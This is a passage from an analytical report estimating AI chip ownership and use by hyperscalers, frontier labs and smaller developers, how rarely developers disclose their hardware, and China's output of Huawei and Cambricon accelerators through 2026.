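| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | about 13% |
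| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | about 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | 7–8% |

Bloomberg's percentages are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes products such as gaming GPUs that hyperscalers hardly buy. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so 19% of the total is about 21% of data-centre revenue. To compare Omdia's chip counts with Bloomberg's shares, Epoch assumes that the five companies together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a figure it chose to fit Bloomberg's. Omdia and Bloomberg agree on how purchases split between the companies, but because of Epoch's assumption, Omdia's counts are not independent evidence of the combined share.

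Capital spending is a useful check on estimates of how much Microsoft and Meta buy from Nvidia, since both rely mainly on Nvidia for AI computing. It is less useful for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on data centres for their own chips, and Amazon's spending includes warehouses. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding its AI work. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised its estimate to about 13%. But when Epoch tried to estimate Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, so the check can rule out large errors but can't settle a difference of two or three points.

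The evidence for Oracle is thinner. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's total, and said that the "vast majority" went on computing equipment because it leases its buildings. Epoch therefore gives it more than half of Meta's share, which would mean just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. That estimate is plausible, because Oracle's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e by September and the company has several other AI customers.

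Epoch's shares for the four cloud companies add up to 46–47%, a little less than Nvidia's "approximately 50%". The last quarter probably explains the difference, because it was the largest of the year and Epoch lowered every hyperscaler's share for that quarter.

Large buyers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of:

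(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

SemiAnalysis estimates that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less than neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips). With h at 50%, hyperscalers get 3–6% more chips than their share of revenue implies.

Some owners disclose enough for Epoch to skip revenue shares. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, reported that it grew from 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023 to 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. That is 1,472 watts for each added GPU, including the rest of the server and other computing equipment. For 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which rose to 850 megawatts. Using estimated watts per chip, Epoch estimated that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e. At typical rental prices, a fleet of that size would have earned about $4.9 billion during the year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

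### The ownership totals

At the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, including nearly 4 million from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft came second with just under 3.5 million, followed by Amazon with 2.5 million, Meta with about 2.3 million and Oracle with just over 1 million. Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

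Researchers know least about the remaining owners. About a quarter of Nvidia's computing power belongs to companies outside Epoch AI's named groups, which Epoch labels "Other". Dozens of neoclouds may own most of this share. Estimates for this category are also prone to error. In April 2026, Epoch found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which had inflated the category by about 1 million H100e and the world total by 5%.

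### Owning and renting

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so they hardly appear in these totals. Ownership can also be shared. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors jointly own some of xAI's data centres and will jointly own Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana.

A hyperscaler can rent out its chips, give them to its own AI lab, or use them to choose advertisements and run other products. Epoch doesn't know which use is largest. A developer's access depends on contracts or on its parent company's decisions, so Epoch estimates it separately. The table gives the estimates for December 2025, along with the chips each developer uses and who owns them.

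| Developer | Estimated use (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main chips | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Nvidia | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google TPU, some Nvidia | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon Trainium2, Google TPU, Nvidia | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Nvidia, AMD | Meta |
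| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Nvidia | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

The September announcement, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), concludes that OpenAI and DeepMind probably led. It puts SpaceXAI slightly lower, at 615,000 H100e. The five estimates in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's working chips at about 16 million H100e, assuming that chips start operating a quarter after sale. On those figures, the five leading developers used a little under 40% of the working total. Some chips probably take longer to install, which would make the developers' share higher.

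### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its own capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing this power by the watts each chip needs. It assumes that each year's additions contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, with a short delay for installation. The result is about 890 H100e per megawatt.

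Reports of OpenAI's cloud bill allow a second estimate:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. From this, allowing for growth during the year, Epoch estimates 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million implied by the power figures. Spending and power are different kinds of evidence, so comparing them is a better check than most in the field. The two estimates agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power only 384,000.

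Both estimates probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Including them could raise the estimates by as much as 25%. Whether to include them is debatable, because they brought OpenAI some revenue in 2025 but OpenAI couldn't move them to research.

The 2025 figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of that year. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small, and Epoch gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Site evidence fits the middle of that range. The two Project Rainier sites, where Epoch once overcounted the chips, probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and it was also renting TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

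Reported spending fits the memo's power figures less well. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo puts its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. Trainium2 chips and TPUs cost less to rent than Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, when it would have added little to the annual bill. These two factors could explain a good part of the gap, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

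In 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its own models, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. It also added CoreWeave as a supplier. In July it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Using four makers' chips gives Anthropic more possible sources of capacity, but its engineers have to make its models run well on all of them.

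### DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

For labs inside larger companies, researchers have to guess how the parent divides its chips. Epoch estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Alphabet's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning computing serves its cloud business. Part of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and Epoch puts this part at 35%. It puts DeepMind's share of the other half at 57%:

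0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That gives about 1.6 million H100e. Only the 50:50 split comes from Google, and Epoch says the other two numbers involve significant guesswork. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's computing. If half goes to the cloud business, only about 10% would remain for consumer chatbots, search, advertising and everything else inside Google, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong or measures something different.

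Alphabet's accounts are weak evidence that DeepMind gets a large share of the chips. A cost category that consists mostly of shared AI research came to $16.8 billion in 2025, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. DeepMind pays less than OpenAI for each unit of computing because it mainly uses TPUs and doesn't pay an outside cloud company.

The estimate for Meta is similar but rests on even less evidence. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running at the end of 2025, which its AI lab shared with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch estimates the lab's share at 33–80%, with a central value of about half. Industry analysts estimated on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Meta said early that year that most of its capital spending would support its core business, but that spending included buildings and equipment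 unrelated to AI. Meta then hired aggressively for the lab, so the statement may have been out of date by December.

The evidence for SpaceXAI is the best of the five, because it had nearly all its chips at two sites and its parent has published details of both. *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's September 2026 count of 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1, and 550,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2. Counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e, the total is about 1.65 million H100e.

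Much of this was no longer available to SpaceXAI. Anthropic had Colossus 1, and Google had agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from October. Subtracting both leaves about 1.1 million H100e, and Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI were renting some of that too. In 2025 the same company had owned the fleet and been its main user, but by late 2026 a count of SpaceX's chips was a poor guide to what SpaceXAI could use. Google owns more AI computing power than anyone else, but it may need Nvidia chips for cloud customers who ask for them, or it may be short of capacity.

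### Installed and announced capacity

Announced new capacity is far larger than anything developers have running. The amounts in the table are not strictly comparable, since some refer to computing equipment and others to whole sites, but the gap is much too wide for that to matter.

| Company | Installed or in use | Planned or contracted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW, end of 2025 | 10 GW campus; 457 MW of AMD chips by early 2028 |
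| Anthropic | about 1.4 GW, end of 2025 | over 3.5 GW in 2026; 14.8 GW of deals for the coming years |
| SpaceX | 1.7 GW, September 2026 | 2.5–3 GW by the end of 2026; 13 GW by the end of 2027 |

OpenAI's largest recent addition is a 10-gigawatt campus leased from a SoftBank subsidiary, as Deutscher (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. Other sites are further along but still unfinished. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that Oracle will have 5.1 million H100e at the New Mexico site for OpenAI at the end of 2028, nearly three times what OpenAI used across all sites at the end of 2025. In Texas, the gas plant for another OpenAI campus received a permit for 2,582 megawatts in November 2026, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The earlier permit covered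 less than half of the power the campus needs.

Anthropic signed computing deals worth about $517 billion in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) gives the capacity they cover as 14.8 gigawatts. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that Anthropic's later prospectus puts its commitments for computing and chips at $895.4 billion through 2045. Two people familiar with the company's plans told the newspaper that Anthropic would have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027.

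Some of these contracts commit the parties to much less than the total amounts reported. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. The fixed periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion. SpaceX can leave too, so Anthropic cannot count on keeping these chips until 2029.

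Customers' payments can show how much of a contract has started. Meta signed a $14.2 billion agreement with CoreWeave in 2025, worth about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $2 billion, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of it. Meta therefore paid at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the contract's full rate.

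SpaceX reports "nameplate" capacity, the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their power draw, which may include GPUs that are not working yet. The company expected nearly 2.2 gigawatts by the end of October 2026, but had not confirmed it by 24 November. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that analysts think 10 gigawatts of new capacity is possible in 2027 if everything goes well, and lists permits, grid connections and power generation among the things that could go wrong.

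The rows of the table overlap because Anthropic's capacity includes chips that SpaceX also counts. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this double counting in its GPU counts by listing each cluster only under its operator, not its tenants. It also separates GPUs into deployed, installing and announced, which is sensible when comparing developers.

### Developers with less to spend

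Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend over $735 billion in 2026, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Smaller developers mostly rent chips, and rental prices give some idea of what they can afford. At $2 an hour per chip, a reasonable price for an H100 in 2025, a thousand H100s cost $17.5 million a year. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which would cost $280 million a year to rent at that price. A university group would pay about $93,000 to rent 64 H100s for a month, a large but possible expense for many research grants.

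Lower rates require longer commitments. SemiAnalysis found in August 2025 that customers on three-year contracts paid about $1.30 an hour for an H100. Renting a thousand H100s at that rate would cost $34 million over the three years, so a start-up would have to commit nearly twice as much to get a price 35% lower. Many start-ups can't be confident that they will still be in business in three years, or that they will need the same chips.

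Prices seem to have risen sharply since then. Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour, while three-year contracts for Blackwell chips cost $3.30 to $3.96 per GPU-hour in August 2025. Google's fee may cover more than the chips, and the right to leave at 90 days' notice is worth something, but a threefold difference is hard to explain without a shortage. Still, one contract can't establish a market price, and a buyer of Google's size might pay extra for 110,000 chips in one place.

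Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July 2026, which would rent about 18,000 GPUs at Google's price per chip. A new company can evidently get a large cluster quickly if investors give it enough money. Such start-ups are limited mainly by money, and the chip shortage raises the amount they need.

Money doesn't always secure enough computing capacity, however. Anthropic ran short in late 2025 because demand had grown faster than it had planned for, and it could not meet all the demand for its coding tool. It then sought capacity from small suppliers too. "Anthropic is gobbling up a lot of the capacity," Erik Bernhardsson said in an article carried by The Indian Express. He runs Modal, a company that sells computing power, so he sees the part of the market where small customers buy. His remark suggests that these customers face more competition, though it doesn't establish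 how many of them went without.

Public evidence on waiting times comes almost entirely from large deals. Google signed with SpaceX in June 2026 for chips available in October. OpenAI will get its first AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave in the first half of 2027 and the full amount by early 2028, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. Both customers wanted whole data halls. Someone who needs only eight GPUs may get them the same day or not at all, and cloud companies don't publish the figures needed to tell which.

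The French developer Mistral rents chips through CoreWeave, according to *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026), a study from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The study also links Poolside, another developer with European ties, to Nvidia hardware. Its source for Mistral is a 2024 CoreWeave announcement, which is only weak evidence of Mistral's current arrangements. The study doesn't give the number of chips for either developer.

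Governments have tried to widen access, but a national project doesn't necessarily give researchers any chips. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for building up computing outside the United States, brought in 15% of the company's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. According to Epoch, companies usually own the projects that governments promote, so a university in one of those countries may still have to rent chips at the market price.

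Public research programmes, such as the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe, award computing time based on applicants' proposals rather than their ability to pay. The size of the machine limits how much time each project can get. A public computer with 5,000 GPUs that divided its time equally among 500 projects would give each the equivalent of ten GPUs for a year. That is enough for many experiments and for training small models, but a project that needed a thousand GPUs at once would use the shares of a hundred projects while it ran.

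Publications are only a rough measure of academic access to chips. Air Street Press counts how often open AI research papers cite particular chips, and projects 49,339 citations for 2026, up 10.7% on 2025 and just above the 2024 peak. Researchers are clearly still getting accelerators. But a paper based on one day's use of a single GPU counts the same as one based on a month's use of a thousand, and some authors work for large companies.

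American export controls are the main obstacle for Chinese developers. Elsewhere, laws mostly affect people who build data centres. For two months in 2026, for example, Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centres. Such delays affect small developers indirectly, by raising prices and reducing the capacity available to rent.

### How rarely developers disclose their hardware

Ríos and colleagues searched for signs of which chips developers had used to train the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May 2026. For each model, they checked up to three documents: its description page, research paper and code repository. Software looked for terms such as the names of chips or of programming tools that work with only one maker's hardware. A language model made the decision where the signs were weak.

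Of the 3,876 models examined, 1,581, or 41%, had evidence of training on Nvidia chips. At least 40% had no evidence of what hardware was used, which leaves less than a fifth with evidence only of other makers' chips. Google was the main user of TPUs. Zhipu AI was the only notable lab whose own documents recorded training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although press reports say DeepSeek has also used them.

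The true rate of disclosure is probably lower than 60%. The software treated a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware, but a description page may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. But the search also missed some disclosures, because some Chinese developers name their chips only in announcements it didn't cover. The sample counts every model once, so a small model trained in an afternoon has the same weight as one that took months.

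Closed models are no better documented. Ríos and colleagues point out that Epoch's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of closed models, and some of those entries come from sources other than the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged using chips from several makers, but neither says which chips trained which model. Developers that name their chips may still not disclose how many they used, for how long, or who owned them. Estimates of access therefore have to rely on data about power, spending and contracts, which exist mainly for the largest developers.

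### Routes to chips by type of developer

| Type of developer | Usual route to chips | Main obstacle | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab inside a hyperscaler (Google DeepMind, Meta) | Parent company's chips, with some rental | Supply: other parts of the company want the same chips | Fair for the parent's total, poor for the lab's share |
| Large independent developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Multi-year rental from several clouds | Supply of finished data centres, then money | Good for OpenAI in 2025, fair for Anthropic, mostly plans for 2026 |
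| Developer whose parent builds its data centres (SpaceXAI) | Parent company's chips | Supply of power and equipment, and competition from tenants | Good for installed chips, weaker for what remains after rentals |
| Well-funded start-up (Reflection AI, Mistral, Poolside) | Rental from a neocloud or another developer | Money, including long commitments | Fair for a few contracts, otherwise poor |
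| Small start-up | Short-term cloud rental | Money | Poor: list prices and remarks by sellers |
| University group | Small clusters, cloud rental, public computers | Money and limited allocations | Poor: no count of chips or of refused requests |
| Public computing programme | Government-funded machines | Money: a fixed budget sets the hours available | Poor on how far supply meets demand |
| Chinese developer | Domestic chips, licensed imports, rental abroad | Law, then domestic supply | Mixed, with large gaps |

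## China's domestic supply of accelerators

Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI accelerators in China in 2025, or 41% of the market there, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei shipped about 812,000, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin 116,000 each. These chips count as domestic because Chinese companies designed and sold them, but many of Huawei's contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, bought before export controls took effect or in breach of them. Once those stocks run out, China's output will depend heavily on its own memory industry, which was only starting to produce HBM in late 2026.

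### The Chinese supply chain

Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators. Cambricon, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2016, designs the Siyuan line. Both rely on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry. Export controls keep extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, so SMIC uses older machines that must pattern the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs. SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of TSMC's N3P, according to Epoch AI.

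Memory is the least developed part of the chain. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM and the fourth largest in the world, with 9.5% of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Turning DRAM into HBM requires making electrical connections through the dies and stacking them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do this work themselves. In China, packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to do it with CXMT's wafers, as Patel and colleagues describe. A smaller company, XMC, also has an HBM line. Huawei designs its own HBM but doesn't say who makes it.

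### Chinese chips with foreign parts

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo.

That stock was large enough to supply every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The older Ascend 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two. If about 50,000 of the 2024 chips and 653,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, the two years' shipments required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, so Huawei didn't need to use up the whole stock.

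The memory came mostly from Samsung, which had won little business from Western accelerator designers and sold 11.4 million HBM stacks directly to Chinese customers. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million stacks, which accounts for part of the unexplained HBM purchases of late 2024. A 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks, so 13 million would supply about 1.6 million chips.

Some HBM still reached China after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues say that the distributors CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, presumably so that the memory could be removed and reused. They believe this trade had stopped by September 2025, though HBM may have continued to arrive by other routes. A teardown of a 910C found TSMC dies alongside HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. IDC counts such a chip as Chinese, although no Chinese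 factory made its most important parts.

### How many Ascends Huawei made in 2025

Published figures for Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. The last column is a calculation from each estimate's mix of chips.

| Source | Ascend chips, 2025 | What the figure measures | Logic dies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | Forecast of production capacity | Unknown |
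| Bernstein | 700,000 (350,000 910B and 350,000 910C) | Output, as reported in the press | 1.05 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 (152,000 910B and 653,000 910C) | Forecast of shipments, whatever the origin of the parts | 1.46 million |
| IDC | about 812,000 | Cards shipped in China | Unknown |

Bernstein and SemiAnalysis both count finished packages, so confusing dies with packages doesn't explain why they disagree. A press report summarised on SemiWiki put Huawei's output at about 1 million dies in 2025 and up to 1.6 million in 2026. The 2025 figure may describe the same output as Bernstein's 700,000 chips. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report of about 300,000 910Cs for 2025. At two dies each, those would use 600,000 of the million dies, leaving enough for 400,000 910Bs at one die each, for a total of 700,000 chips.

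SemiAnalysis counts 15% more chips than Bernstein, but the gap in computing power is larger because many more of SemiAnalysis's chips are 910Cs, which have about 2.5 times the rated speed of a 910B. With Epoch AI's usual specifications for each chip, Bernstein's count comes to about 400,000 H100e and SemiAnalysis's to about 580,000. Epoch trusts SemiAnalysis more on the 910C because SemiAnalysis's report is far more detailed. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

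The Commerce Department's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary for export controls, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that Huawei's "production capacity" for the year would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Kessler gave an upper limit, but Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) soon reported it as the number Huawei would be able to make, "just 200,000".

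Epoch AI suggests that Kessler may have meant chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. But CXMT produced very little HBM in 2025, so a count of those chips should have been far below 200,000. The figure would fit better as a count of chips with SMIC dies and memory from any supplier. On that reading, Kessler would still have been much more pessimistic about SMIC's output than Patel and colleagues, who expected it to produce enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Whatever he meant, 200,000 is a poor guide to how many Ascends Chinese customers received.

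IDC's figure is the best evidence on shipments because IDC compiled it after the year ended. It is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's forecast. IDC's method isn't public, so the two figures could share sources, but readers can compare IDC's figure for Cambricon with the company's accounts.

### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, made 127,673 chips and sold 117,436 in 2025, according to its annual report. These totals include small "edge" chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI removes these chips from the totals in three steps.

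Epoch first works out the 2024 figures from the reported growth rates. Sales grew by 201.57% in 2025, so Cambricon must have sold about 38,943 chips in 2024. Production grew by 409.84%, so it must have made about 25,042 chips in 2024. Epoch treats all the chips made that year as Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's data-centre accelerator, and attributes the other 13,901 sales to edge chips.

It then divides 2024 edge revenue of 6.54 million yuan by 13,901 chips, which gives about 471 yuan each. Finally it applies that price to 2025:

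edge chips = 3.393 million yuan ÷ 471 yuan ≈ 7,204

Siyuan 590s = 117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232

The 2024 split is the weak point because Cambricon's production figure covers all its products, so some of the 25,042 may have been edge chips. Some of that year's sales may also have come from older stock. Outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024 support the split, as do purchases by Cambricon's largest customer. That customer, probably ByteDance, accounted for 79.1% of revenue in 2024, and ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of the chips, or about 80% of 25,042.

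The 2025 result would hold even if the assumptions about edge chips were far off. If edge chips cost half as much as assumed, the estimate of Cambricon's sales would be about 103,000 Siyuan 590s. If it sold no edge chips at all, the estimate would be 117,436. IDC's figure of 116,000 falls within that range, which is some reason to trust its Huawei figure too.

Cambricon adds little to China's computing power. Epoch AI rates a Siyuan 590 at 0.26 H100e, so the 110,232 chips equal about 29,000 H100e, roughly 5% of Huawei's output. The company reportedly aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026. It shipped 5% of the 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of the year, according to IDC figures reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That is about 100,000 chips, so Cambricon would have to ship four times as many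 in the second half to meet its target.

### Where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The H100e figures in the table come from applying Epoch AI's conversion method to each group.

| Ascend model | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
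| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Huawei's 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies. Their rated speed at 8 bits is about half the H100's, while the older 910C reaches about 80% of the H100's rated speed at 16 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200. That comparison probably relies on the 950PR's 4-bit rate, which only matches the H100's 8-bit rate.

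Huawei seems to have designed the 950PR to get around the HBM shortage. The chip probably uses a form of LPDDR, the memory found in phones, which CXMT already made in volume at the start of 2026. It has as much memory as a 910C but only half the bandwidth. The 750,000 figure is a reported Huawei plan, so half of Epoch AI's total comes from a company target. The total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but both numbers draw on Huawei's plans.

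The stockpile estimate starts with 13 million stacks of 16 GB, or 208 million GB, of which Epoch AI assumes Huawei received 80%. Huawei had already made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. With a fifth of packages failing, those used about 122 million GB:

remaining stock = 208 × 0.8 − 122 ≈ 45 million GB

910Cs from the remaining stock = 45 million × 0.8 ÷ 128 ≈ 280,000

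Smuggled HBM used in 2025 would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, raising the total from 280,000 to 430,000. The 280,000 figure assumes an 80% share. At 70%, the stockpile would support about 150,000 chips, and at 90%, about 410,000.

The figures for smuggled HBM are even weaker. Epoch AI estimates the quantity by treating unusually high revenue at CoAsia and Faraday as sales of restricted HBM and dividing it by an assumed price of $15 per GB. It calls the result highly speculative and says to treat it as a scenario. The HBM estimated for 2026 is enough for only 80,000 chips.

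The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may also be too high. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, so a delay of a few months would push many of these chips into 2027. Without any of them, Huawei's total would fall to 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100e.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100e. Huawei would therefore produce about a quarter as many chips but only 3.8% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty intervals, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's computing power, or about 1.4 million H100e if Nvidia's output is exactly 23 million.

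Other forecasts for 2026 are lower or cover something different. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, according to Feith's (2026) testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. The upper estimate equals 400,000 H100e if a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, or 600,000 if it counts as 3.75. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators, 136% more than in 2025, with Huawei supplying over half. That implies only about 900,000 in 2025, just over half of IDC's total, so DIGITIMES must be leaving out many weaker chips.

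### Shipments so far in 2026

Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators from January to June 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to IDC's latest count, reported by Baptista and Pan. To reach 1.5 million for the year, it would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half.

That is a large increase, but Huawei managed a similar one in 2025. If it shipped just over 300,000 chips in the first half of that year, it shipped about 500,000 in the second, and the same pattern in 2026 would give roughly 1.5 million. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* repeats a *Financial Times* report that, based on orders, Huawei's AI chip revenue would rise by at least 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion. At a constant average price, a 60% rise would mean about 1.3 million chips, slightly fewer than the shipment pattern implies.

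Reports from September suggest that weak demand isn't limiting shipments. Huawei's Eric Xu said the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China and had no plans for large exports, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers also raised the prices of their current and previous chips by 20–50% that month because HBM had become so expensive, according to a Reuters report summarised by the Russian technology site CNews.

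### What limits output

Patel and colleagues argue that HBM is the bottleneck. In September 2025 they estimated that SMIC would have 45,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the available logic dies, but they expected about 300,000 with only Chinese HBM.

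A rough calculation suggests that SMIC could make enough logic dies for the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch's estimate. Each 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², and about 140 such dies fit on a wafer. Suppose only 40% of the dies and 80% of the packages work. Each wafer then yields about 23 chips, so Huawei would need about 47,000 wafers, or 3,900 a month. That is less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. Even if only 20% of the dies worked, Huawei would need less than a fifth of it. SMIC also serves phone makers and other accelerator designers, but Huawei could probably obtain that much because of its importance to Beijing.

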